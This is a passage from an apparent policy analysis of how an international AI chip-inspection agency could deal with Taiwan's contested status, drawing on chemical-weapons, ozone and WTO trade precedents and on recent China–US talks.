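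Applied to missing dies, the same formula would be a weak deterrent. Analysts have put the price of a five-nanometre wafer at around $17,000. Each wafer yields about 44 working dies, so a die costs less than $400 and 4,000 dies would be worth about $1.5 million at the foundry. Twice that is $3 million, about a fortieth of what the finished accelerators would sell for. An AI treaty would need penalties based on the chips' computing power or final price.

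If the dies had gone to an American company or laboratory, the United States would also have to report a violation by its own side to a board that includes China.

Under a contract, TSMC would have to search its own premises, reconcile its records and pay whatever the contract required. If someone had smuggled the dies out, the company would probably call the Taiwanese police. The police could investigate the theft under ordinary law, but would not have to tell the agency what they found.

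Beijing's vote would matter most in the council that Scher and colleagues propose, because that council would decide by consensus. China could block a finding that embarrassed it, for instance that the dies had reached a Chinese buyer, and the United States could block a similar finding about an American buyer. The IAEA's Board, where China has a seat, usually needs only a majority, so Beijing can already vote on whether Taiwan has broken its nuclear commitments but cannot decide the question alone.

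The agency's founders might try to bar a government from voting on violations in its own territory. Beijing would then have to choose between claiming Taiwan and voting on dies missing from a Taiwanese factory, and would surely reject the rule as a trap. The founders could instead bar whichever government had declared the factory to the agency. Beijing could then vote on a factory that Taipei had declared, without giving up its claim to Taiwan.

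Even that rule would not work under the American route if the council had only two members, because once the United States stood aside, China alone would decide whether an American guarantee had failed. The founders could leave the count to the technical staff, allow appeals to arbitrators, and have the council vote only on the response.

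## Rules against trade with non-members: the chemical weapons precedent

Every way for the agency to inspect Taiwan's fabs depends on its members being able to keep trading with Taiwan while it stays outside the treaty. Many proposals would forbid that trade, because they enforce AI rules by denying chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone who has not joined. Governments adopt such a non-party trade rule to make staying out expensive. But Taiwan cannot join a treaty that is open only to states, so it and the companies that buy its chips would bear the cost even if it wanted to join. The dispute over Taiwan's status could therefore disrupt even an agency that never asked to inspect Taiwan's fabs.

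### Certified jurisdictions and chip export controls

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of the idea. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify "state jurisdictions", rather than companies, for meeting them. A jurisdiction could meet the standards by licensing the developers of the largest models and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for all the chips they bought from manufacturers.

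Members would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to that jurisdiction. The export controls would probably hurt Taiwan more than the import ban, because its fabs depend on foreign machines. TSMC could avoid much of the import ban by using only AI systems trained in certified countries.

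Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring a government to write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, without depending on anyone's willingness to punish a violator. But this would stop a friendly government from quietly exempting Taiwan. If the Netherlands kept selling lithography machines to TSMC, it could lose its certificate. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could weaken or end the arrangement.

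The design has no clause for a producer that is not a state, although two of the precedents it is modeled on allow for such a producer. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, assesses "jurisdictions". Taiwan is not a member, but both it and China belong to the task force's regional partner, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, where Taiwan is called "Chinese Taipei". *Taiwan's Marginalized Role in International Security* (Glaser and Vitello, 2015), a report partly funded by Taipei's office in Washington, recommends admitting Taiwan to the task force.

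The other model is the US Federal Aviation Administration's programme for assessing foreign aviation regulators, which gives Taiwan a passing grade even though ICAO excludes it. The United States could assess Taiwan's chip controls in the same way, but China would then have to trust the American assessment.

Later work on verification also relies on export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says they help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to cooperate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. By default, parties would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-party states "or entities outside a Party State". Sales of other chips made on 28-nanometre or finer processes, and of the equipment to make them, would need permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan adhere to the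 treaty without signing it, but the trade article makes no exception for a territory that does so.

A producer outside this treaty could face more than lost trade, because the draft allows "protective actions", including cyberattacks and the seizure of chip clusters, against anyone working towards the kind of AI it prohibits. It treats these actions as a last resort and forbids using them as a pretext to take territory. Making chips would not by itself justify such actions, but Beijing could cite uninspected production in Taiwan as evidence that someone was preparing to break the rules.

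### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force on 29 April 1997, already restricts its members' trade with non-members such as Taiwan. The treaty bans chemical weapons and sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists warfare agents and their closest precursors. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosphorus oxychloride, which some makers of chips and solar cells use to add phosphorus to silicon.

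Since 29 April 2000, states parties have been allowed to send and receive Schedule 2 chemicals only among themselves. The three-year delay gave governments time to join. In May 2000 the parties exempted mixtures containing small amounts of these chemicals, along with consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

Parties may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members if the recipient state provides an end-use certificate. The certificate lists the quantities, the purposes and the users' names and addresses. The state also promises in it that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or pass them on to another country. American regulations require a certificate from the government of the importing "destination", a word that covers Taiwan without calling it a state.

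The convention had 193 parties by July 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside but could join, while Taiwan cannot. Taipei declared in August 2002 that it complied with the convention, but this did not lift the Schedule 2 ban, which applies to non-members whether or not they comply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, could not verify the declaration because its routine inspection rights cover only the parties.

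Beijing treats the convention as applying to Taiwan through China's membership. The ministry lists Taiwan with Hong Kong and Macao under one heading on how the convention applies. Hong Kong and Macao regulate the chemicals locally and send their declarations to the OPCW through the central government. Accepting that model would require Taipei to report to Beijing. Beijing does not object to inspection itself, since China had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025.

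If other governments accepted Beijing's claim to Taiwan, the ban would no longer apply, because Taiwan would be part of China, a state party. But China would then owe the OPCW declarations about plants it does not control, and exporters' governments would be endorsing its claim whenever they approved a sale to Taiwan. The United States does not count Taiwan as part of a state party when it licenses these exports.

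The cost to Taiwan's chemical industry is hard to measure. Until 2017 the international customs code had no separate headings for many of the scheduled chemicals, and the UN's trade database does not list Taiwan by name. The industry as a whole probably lost little, because Schedule 2 chemicals are niche products and Taiwan's petrochemical companies continued to expand after 2000. Individual firms that used or sold these chemicals may still have lost business.

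This outcome is less favourable to Taiwan than the IAEA's, mainly because China was an original party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW had no older agreement with Taipei to continue. An AI agency that China helped found would be in the same position.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. It also restricts trade with states that have not joined, but paragraph 8 of Article 4 allows parties to trade with such a state if a meeting of the parties finds that it follows the protocol's rules and has supplied data to prove it. A decision on applying this paragraph to Colombia is listed with UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, on trade with non-parties.

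Taiwan had a good practical case for the same treatment because it followed the developed countries' timetable and phased out CFCs by 1996. But paragraph 8 refers to a "State", and China had joined the protocol in 1991. British government files describe how other governments tried to get around the problem. Britain had a commercial interest in a solution because Hong Kong, then a British colony, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned plants on the island.

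At the Montreal Protocol parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, British officials explored two ways to apply the protocol to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. The parties could take a decision under a general clause that allows any action needed to achieve the protocol's purposes, or reach an informal understanding about Article 4. According to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a public statement by Taiwan's representatives at the meeting ended hopes of Chinese agreement.

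The parties could have outvoted China by a two-thirds majority, but Hogwood (1993) thought this unlikely in an internal memo, *Montreal Protocol*. Britain's environment department considered China's participation "the jewel in the crown", and several European governments wanted any solution to be acceptable to China. China did not need a veto because the other parties feared it would leave.

The British therefore adopted an American interpretation of Article 4, which restricts trade with "any State not party". Britain did not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could argue that the restrictions did not apply. In *Montreal Protocol*, Barrett (1993), a Foreign Office legal adviser, considered this interpretation legitimate but "rather literal", and not fully consistent with the protocol's environmental aims. She warned that the alternative might be a ban on trade with Taiwan that nobody could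 lift.

European law was an obstacle because it referred to "non-Parties", without the word "State", and the European Commission took this to include Taiwan. British officials spent the first half of 1993 trying to get "State" added. In June, Barrett found that a new draft regulation used "any State not party" in four of its five articles on trade with non-parties.

The literal reading protected trade but removed the means of making Taiwan comply. Hogwood acknowledged that Britain could tell Taiwan to follow the protocol but would have difficulty enforcing it. An AI agency could not accept the same arrangement, because Taiwan would continue to export chips that no one counted.

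The European Union later found a better solution in its ozone regulations of 2000 and 2009, which apply the trade ban to any "territory not covered by the Protocol" as well as to states outside it. The European Commission may lift the ban if the territory's authorities comply fully and submit the required data. This keeps the incentive to comply and lets Taiwan qualify without being called a state.

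| Rule | Who is outside | How an outsider can trade |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Everyone except states parties | By joining, with small exceptions for mixtures and retail goods |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 | States not party | With an end-use certificate |
| Montreal Protocol | "Any State not party" | After the parties find that it complies |
| EU ozone regulations of 2000 and 2009 | States not party and territories the protocol does not cover | After a finding of compliance; for a territory, the Commission decides |
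| Trager and colleagues | Uncertified jurisdictions | By obtaining certification |
| Scher and colleagues | Non-party states and entities outside a party state | Only if the agency overrides a presumption of refusal |

### Whether trade law would protect Taiwan

Taiwan has gained legal rights since 1993 by joining the WTO. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a letter on the British plan, anticipated that Taiwan could challenge restrictions on its goods as discriminatory once it joined the trade system. Fletcher, the official who wrote the letter, thought governments could defend such restrictions on health grounds if Taiwan's CFC policy fell short of the protocol. They would have to treat countries alike where the same conditions prevailed, and he counted a government's CFC policy as one of those conditions.

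By the same reasoning, if Taiwan's fabs accepted the same inspections as members' fabs, Taiwan could argue that a ban was discriminatory. It could also cite a 1998 WTO ruling against the United States, which admitted shrimp only from countries it had certified for protecting sea turtles. The WTO's appeal judges objected that the United States had shut out shrimp caught with the right equipment because they came from uncertified countries.

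Trager and colleagues think that trade controls based on agreed AI standards would probably satisfy WTO rules. They note that a panel might ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available, which would help Taiwan if it had offered inspections. But WTO rules also allow measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and governments would surely invoke that exception for advanced chips. Even if Taiwan won its case, the losing government could block the ruling by appealing. WTO law would therefore strengthen Taiwan's argument for an exemption from the controls but would not guarantee one.

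### Who would pay for a chip ban

A chip ban would cost the buyers much more than the Schedule 2 ban did, because they could not quickly replace Taiwan as a supplier. The foundry in the earlier example makes 441,000 working accelerator dies a month from 10,000 wafers. A halt would cost it about $170 million a month in wafer sales, at $17,000 a wafer. The finished accelerators would sell for nearly $14 billion at 2025 prices, about 80 times as much. Most of the lost revenue would fall on the companies that design the chips, supply their memory and use them in data centres.

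The ban's effects would also depend on whether it covered imports from non-members or exports to them. A ban on imports from Taiwan would immediately stop members from buying its chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead restricts what members sell to non-members, so TSMC could keep working for a while with the machines it already has, but its output would fall as it ran short of spare parts and servicing. Much of the same equipment makes both AI chips and phone processors, so a rule intended for AI would eventually reduce the supply of both.

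Chinese companies would bear part of the cost. In 2022 more than half of Taiwan's chip exports by value went to mainland China and Hong Kong, although factories there put many of the chips into products for other countries. Phone makers such as Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo depend heavily on processors made by TSMC. Chinese companies that buy Nvidia chips under American export licences also depend heavily on TSMC, which makes those chips.

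A ban on trade with Taiwan would hurt Chinese AI developers less than American ones, because Chinese developers increasingly use mainland fabs. Beijing might even welcome a ban that slowed American AI companies, if it were willing to accept the shortage of phone chips. Washington would also see this advantage for China and would be unlikely to sign a treaty that cut off Taiwan without an exception.

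### Leverage over Taipei

A rule against trade with non-members could give Beijing more leverage over Taipei if China could block an exception for Taiwan. Beijing could offer to lift the ban if Taipei sent its declarations through the central government, as Hong Kong does with chemicals. The longer the ban lasted, the more pressure Taipei would face from TSMC and its customers to agree.

The same losses would give other governments a reason to resist. In 1993, Britain looked for a reading of the protocol that would exempt Taiwan, even though only a modest trade in CFCs was at stake. Governments that depended on Taiwan's chips would have far more reason to do so. If the treaty gave them no lawful way to keep buying, they might ignore the ban, and it would then lose its force against countries that had chosen not to join.

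Beijing's leverage would depend largely on what happened when members failed to agree. If the council decided by consensus and trade with Taiwan was banned until members granted an exception, China could keep the ban in place by withholding its consent. If trade could continue until members agreed to stop it, Beijing would have to persuade the others to give up Taiwanese chips. The founders would have to settle the exception in the treaty itself, while Washington could still refuse to sign. Buyers will also have less interest in protecting Taiwan as more chip production moves to Arizona, so an exception left for later could be harder to obtain.

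### An exception in one sentence

The exception could combine the EU's ozone rule with the WTO category under which Taiwan already trades:

> Members shall treat a separate customs territory outside this agreement as a party for the purposes of this agreement's trade rules, as long as the agency's technical staff certify that the authorities licensing chip factories there admit inspectors and meet the production rules. This treatment does not prejudice any claim about the territory's status.

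This would give Taiwan less than the "chip-producing entity" clause based on fisheries treaties would, since Taiwan would have no vote or seat. It would not have to sign the treaty, but it would have to admit inspectors to keep its certificate.

Beijing would probably object that the certificate treats Taipei as an authority able to meet international obligations on its own. It could also repeat that China's membership already covers Taiwan, and propose adding "with the consent of the state concerned". China could then withhold consent whenever it disliked the government in Taipei, much as it has done over the World Health Assembly.

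The founders would also have to limit the council's power over the certificate. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Beijing could use its veto over the technical body to block certification even if the fabs passed every inspection. Under the treaty, a certificate could instead remain valid unless the whole council agreed to withdraw it. Beijing could reasonably object that Washington could then protect Taiwan's certificate after chips had gone missing on their way to an American laboratory. To address this objection, the founders could require the technical staff to suspend the certificate automatically if a fab refused to admit inspectors or failed to explain missing chips by a fixed deadline.

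## How much Taiwan would weigh in Beijing's decision

A fisheries-style instrument, a letter from a technical office or an exception in the trade rules would help only if Beijing wanted the AI agency enough to accept it. The fourth premise is that Beijing would care more about a breach of the one-China principle than about what it would gain from the agency. Beijing has twice cut off talks with Washington over Taiwan since 2022, which gives this premise some support. But it later resumed most of those talks, and in 2026 it opened a new dialogue on AI with the United States while the dispute over Taiwan continued.

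### Refusing, suspending and bargaining

Beijing could refuse to join because of Taiwan, join and later stop cooperating when it objected to a US action on Taiwan, or demand concessions on Taiwan as a condition of taking part. A refusal would at least come before the other members had opened their data centres and begun to rely on the count, whereas a suspension would come afterwards. A successful bargain might keep the agency intact but harm Taiwan's interests.

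Most of the clear cases of Beijing refusing to take part in international organisations over Taiwan are old. Beijing left the Olympic movement in 1958 because the movement recognised a committee in Taiwan. It returned in 1979, after the International Olympic Committee decided that the Taiwanese team should compete as "Chinese Taipei". Since taking China's seat at the UN, Beijing has more often joined organisations and asked them to change how they treat Taiwan, as it did at the IAEA in 1983. The risk that Beijing would suspend cooperation over Taiwan is now better documented than the risk that it would refuse to join.

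### The talks Beijing cut off in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei on 2 and 3 August 2022, the first Speaker of the US House of Representatives to go there in 25 years. In response, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields on 5 August (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

| Channel | What it covered | When it resumed |
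|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talks | Contact between senior American and Chinese commanders in the region | September 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | Regular meetings of defence officials | January 2024 |
| Maritime safety meetings | Preventing dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft | April 2024 |
| Repatriation | Returning Chinese citizens who were in the United States illegally | By mid-2024 |
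| Criminal cases and transnational crime (two measures) | Legal assistance and police cooperation | Partly; the two countries were working together against online fraud by 2026 |
| Counternarcotics | Mainly the chemicals used to make fentanyl | January 2024 |
| Climate change | Talks on cutting emissions | November 2022 |

The climate talks resumed after about three months, but the military talks took 17 to 25 months. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to restart military communications at their November 2023 summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. An analyst later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that rebuilding some of the channels had taken a lot of effort.

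Pelosi's visit explains the start of the suspension better than its length. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. That June Beijing refused a meeting between the two defence ministers because Washington had sanctions on the Chinese minister, Li Shangfu. Beijing removed Li in October, a month before the leaders agreed to resume military contact. Washington never publicly promised to stop such visits to Taiwan, so Beijing apparently used the suspension as a penalty and ended it without that concession.

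All eight measures concerned dealings with the United States alone. Beijing did not leave any international organisation over the visit, and it sent a delegation to the UN climate conference in Egypt that November, when its climate talks with Washington were just restarting. This suggests that Beijing would be less likely to suspend its participation in an agency with many members than in one run by a two-member council. The founding council that Scher and colleagues propose would be much like the bilateral channels that Beijing cut off.

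Beijing has also used its UN Security Council veto to punish governments for their dealings with Taipei. In January 1997 it vetoed a mission of 155 military observers to Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. It let the mission go ahead ten days later, after talks with the Guatemalan government. In February 1999 it vetoed the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia, which had recognised Taiwan the month before, and the force had to leave. If the AI agency's council decided by consensus, China could likewise block inspections on its own.

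A suspension as long as the one in 2022 would seriously damage a chip count. A mainland foundry a tenth the size of the one in the earlier example would start 1,000 wafers a month for the same kind of die. If inspectors lost access for 17 months and 70 per cent of the dies worked, the foundry could make about 750,000 uncounted working dies. Even a 30 per cent yield would produce more than 320,000.

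### The arms-control talks Beijing halted in July 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. They issued no joint statement, according to Kulacki (2024) in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*. The Americans had hoped to learn more about China's nuclear forces, but one senior official complained that they had learned nothing new.

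On 17 July 2024, Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that Beijing would hold off on another round of nuclear talks because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four sales that Washington had approved since the November 2023 meeting, worth slightly over $1 billion in total. They covered military electronics, spare parts for F-16 fighters, drones, and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking. Congress had also set aside $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan.

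Beijing gave up little by halting the consultations. They were at an early stage, and nobody expected formal negotiations soon, according to Reuters' *China says it has halted arms-control talks with US over Taiwan* (2024). The Biden administration wanted to keep nuclear talks separate from other disputes, an approach it called "compartmentalization". Lin in effect rejected this approach when he said that Washington must first respect China's "core interests", a term Beijing uses for Taiwan among other things.

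The halt lasted longer than any of the 2022 suspensions with a clearly dated end. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China and the United States have not held another such arms-control meeting since November 2023. There has been some lower-profile contact. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026) reported that a US delegation was due to discuss nuclear weapons with Chinese officials in Geneva in February 2026. Officials also met quietly during 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

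On 19 November 2026, 28 months after the halt, Xi, Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia announced in Shenzhen that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals. A month earlier, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, China's embassy in Washington had said that arms-control talks were possible if the United States respected Beijing's key interests. Washington may have offered something on Taiwan in private, but the joint statement does not mention the island.

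### Arms sales, summits and AI talks since 2024

Beijing did not always refuse to separate issues. In November 2024, with the arms-control consultations still suspended, Xi and Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge required no inspections, but it covered both AI and nuclear weapons, two subjects on which Beijing might have been expected to withhold cooperation. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than other agreements on either subject.

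In December 2025 the Trump administration announced arms packages for Taiwan worth more than $10 billion, about ten times the total that preceded the halt in 2024. Beijing imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held military exercises around the island, but it still received Trump for a state visit the following May. This suggests that the size of the arms sales did not determine Beijing's response, since it would otherwise have cancelled more in 2025 than in 2024.

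Trump's visit to Beijing also showed how Taiwan could become part of a bargain. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Xi raised arms sales to Taiwan during the visit. Trump then said he was holding up a further package, worth between $12 billion and $14 billion, and that the decision "depends on China". He called the package "a very good negotiating chip". Washington had assured Taipei in 1982 that it would not consult Beijing on arms sales, but Trump said he could not use such an old agreement as a reason to refuse to discuss them. Taipei therefore has reason to worry about what an American president might concede to get China to sign an AI treaty.

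At their second summit of the year, at the White House on 24 September, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use it, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) kept "artificial intelligence". The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

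Taiwan is not among the summit's eight outcomes. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists it as one of the difficult questions left unresolved. The AI dialogue went ahead anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China had launched it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi raised AI and Taiwan as separate points. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he wanted closer coordination on AI safety and asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, which is established American wording but weaker than the "opposes" Beijing would prefer. Hours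 earlier, Taiwan's government had said the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

In the published accounts, Beijing has linked Taiwan to arms-control talks and to overall relations, but not to the AI dialogue. This is only modest evidence against the fourth premise, because an exchange of views requires little of Beijing and nothing of Taipei. Beijing could also easily suspend the dialogue in a new crisis. In 2022 it suspended cooperation on drugs and repatriation, both of which Xi later praised at the Shenzhen meeting.

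### Chinese statements on Taiwan, chips and AI governance

Chinese officials often connect Taiwan with chips; the Taiwan Affairs Office, for example, has accused the DPP of giving TSMC away to the United States. Officials also connect chips with AI, mainly when criticising American export controls. Statements that connect Taiwan, chips and AI governance are harder to find, and Beijing's main statements on AI governance in 2026 set no condition about Taiwan.

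At a briefing on 31 July, soon after WAICO was founded, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called the UN the main channel for governing AI, said that all countries were welcome in WAICO, and warned that too much regulation would stifle innovation (China Daily, 2026). Taiwan does not appear in the newspaper's account. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) describes a Chinese position paper, also from July, that asked countries to respect each other's "digital sovereignty". Beijing could easily argue that an agency dealing directly with Taipei infringed China's digital sovereignty.

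Beijing has not publicly promised to reject an agency that inspects chip production in Taiwan. This helps negotiators somewhat, because Beijing could accept a compromise without appearing to back down. A compromise would be more embarrassing at the World Health Assembly, where Beijing has repeatedly stated its condition for Taiwan's participation.

But Beijing's silence does not show that it is indifferent. No government has formally proposed sending international chip inspectors to Hsinchu, so Chinese diplomats have had no text to reject. They may also think the one-China principle already covers the case. Beijing also sometimes negotiates such matters in private, as it did before entering APEC.

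### Rival groupings for chips and AI

Taiwan's chip industry is increasingly part of an American-led effort to keep advanced technology among friendly countries. The effort's main forum is Pax Silica, a grouping on chip and AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ChinaTechNews counted 25 signatories of its declaration by August 2026. Taiwan contributed to the first summit as a guest but did not sign the declaration with the founders. In January 2026 Washington and Taipei issued a separate joint statement supporting the declaration. Thus even an American-led grouping without China as a member involved Taiwan without having it sign beside states.

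At the second summit, in June 2026, a senior American diplomat said that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The State Department then drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI. ChinaTechNews reported in August that the department used the draft to warn them against "duplicative initiatives" and wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not mention China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August. But the department apparently wanted to make countries choose between the American and Chinese camps.

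On 12 November 2026, China's foreign ministry accused the Group of Seven (G7), which includes the United States, of interference and "Cold War thinking" after the group's foreign ministers supported Taiwan's meaningful participation in international organisations, according to Anadolu's *China accuses G7 of 'Cold War thinking' over Taiwan statement*. Beijing did not let the dispute disrupt the summit a week later, when Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen.

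The division into camps would make an AI agency harder to create even if Taiwan's status were settled. China could see an agency founded by Pax Silica members as a way to keep it behind in AI. It would probably also see an inspection agreement with Taipei as tying Taiwan's fabs more closely to the American side. Washington's concern is that an agency that gave China figures on TSMC's output would share information about the supply chain that Pax Silica exists to protect.

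### What China would gain, and what it would have to show

Inspections in Taiwan would benefit China mainly by counting the chips that go to American developers. If the treaty capped production, China could use the count to check that its main rival was keeping to the cap. In return, China would have to open its own fabs. Inspectors there could learn how many AI chips SMIC makes, what share of them work and which foreign machines it relies on. American officials could use that information to aim export controls at the weakest points in Chinese production. Inspectors might also find chips that Chinese companies had obtained despite the controls, like the TSMC dies inside Huawei's accelerator. Chip controls remained in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*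 (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations.

China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it would hesitate to accept inspection on equal terms. In 2024 American officials estimated that China had 500 operational warheads, against an American stockpile of about 3,700. A country with the smaller force can have good reason to keep that force's size and location uncertain. But Beijing may be growing more flexible. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing for such visits and the two governments were discussing them. If Beijing accepted visits to nuclear sites, it would be harder to argue that its chip fabs were too sensitive for inspectors.

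A simple inequality shows when Taiwan would decide the outcome. Let *B* be what Beijing expects to gain from the agency, *F* the cost of opening its own facilities, and *T* the political cost of the arrangement for Taiwan. Beijing joins if

B > F + T.

Taiwan keeps China out only if *B* is larger than *F* but smaller than *F* + *T*. If *B* is smaller than *F*, Beijing would refuse whatever the treaty said about Taiwan. If *B* is larger than both costs together, Beijing would join while protesting the treaty's treatment of Taiwan.

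Nobody can put reliable numbers on *T*, *F* and *B*, but founders can influence all three. A familiar label for Taiwan and a non-governmental relation would lower *T*. Protecting the detailed records of Chinese fabs would lower *F*, and giving China better information about American data centres would raise *B*. A negotiator who could not improve the wording on Taiwan might therefore still persuade China to join by improving the rest of the offer. *T* would also change with events, and would probably be higher under Lai than under a president who accepted the 1992 Consensus, and higher still after a visit like Pelosi's.

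### Telling a reason from a pretext

Beijing might cite Taiwan as its reason for refusing to join even if it mainly wanted to protect its fabs. Taiwan would be a convenient explanation because citing it is popular at home and puts the blame on Washington. In 2024 Lin said that responsibility for the halt lay fully with the United States. Taiwan is the real obstacle only if Beijing would join without the dispute, and its behaviour in negotiations could provide some clues about that.

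| What to observe | Taiwan is probably the reason if Beijing | Taiwan is probably a pretext if Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| An offer of wording it has accepted elsewhere, such as the IAEA's | Accepts it or asks for a specific change | Rejects it and proposes nothing else |
| An agency that does not involve Taiwan, for example one that only tests models | Is willing to join | Refuses that as well |
| An offer to relax inspections of mainland fabs | Keeps its objection about Taiwan | Drops the objection |
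| The end of the grievance over Taiwan | Returns to the talks | Raises a new objection |

China's entry into the IAEA fits the middle column, because Beijing asked for a specific change and stayed when the inspections in Taiwan continued. Taiwan was very probably the real reason for the August 2022 suspensions too, because Beijing announced them two days after Pelosi left Taiwan and included fields where China also had something to gain.

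Taiwan's role in China's July 2024 halt to nuclear talks is less clear. American officials had already complained that Beijing showed little interest in steps to reduce nuclear risks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine described Taiwan as "an excuse" for a government that had long avoided such talks. Kulacki notes that Lin also cited other American conduct that had damaged trust. He thinks the causes may have included American tariffs, limits on China's access to technology, military activity near its borders, and disappointing talks between experts in Shanghai. An arms-control researcher who attended the Shanghai talks for China told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart".

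Events in 2026 also suggest that Beijing's decision would depend on more than Taiwan. On the morning of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News that China would stop building nuclear weapons only if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. His account may be imprecise, but the demand he described concerned American warheads, not Taiwan. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi did not repeat that demand in his statement before the meeting. NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, blames "strategic competition" for derailing official cooperation on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met near Beijing in July.

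An AI agency's founders could also underestimate Taiwan's role, because Beijing can act over Taiwan while giving another reason. When China vetoed extending the UN force in Macedonia in 1999, it said the situation had become stable. Most diplomats thought the real reason was Macedonia's recognition of Taiwan. If China rejected an AI agency, citing intrusive inspections, the founders should still ask privately whether a different arrangement for Taiwan would change its answer.

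Negotiators could learn more about how much Taiwan matters to Beijing by controlling the order of the talks. If they offered Beijing an acceptable formula on Taiwan before discussing mainland fabs, Beijing would find it hard to blame a later refusal on Taiwan. If they left both questions to the end, Beijing could use either to explain a refusal.

### If Washington or Taipei refused

The United States might be the first to reject an agency. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, Stan reports. An agency with inspectors would go much further than the dialogue he was defending. While Washington holds this position, the founders cannot find out whether Taiwan would keep China out of an agency that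 both powers helped create.

A later administration might support the idea but fail to win the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty needs. Senators who support Taiwan could object to the label "Taiwan, China" or to a Chinese vote on inspections in Hsinchu. Others might use Taiwan as a pretext of their own, because defending a democracy would be easier to explain to voters than protecting American companies from inspection. The same observations would help show whether senators cared more about Taiwan or about inspections of American companies.

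Taipei has also refused to take part in an organisation because of the terms agreed to bring Beijing in. When China joined the Asian Development Bank in 1986, the bank let Taiwan stay but renamed it "Taipei, China". Taiwan boycotted the bank's annual meetings that year and the next, then returned in 1988 under protest. A similar boycott would be much harder for an AI agency to cope with than it was for the bank.

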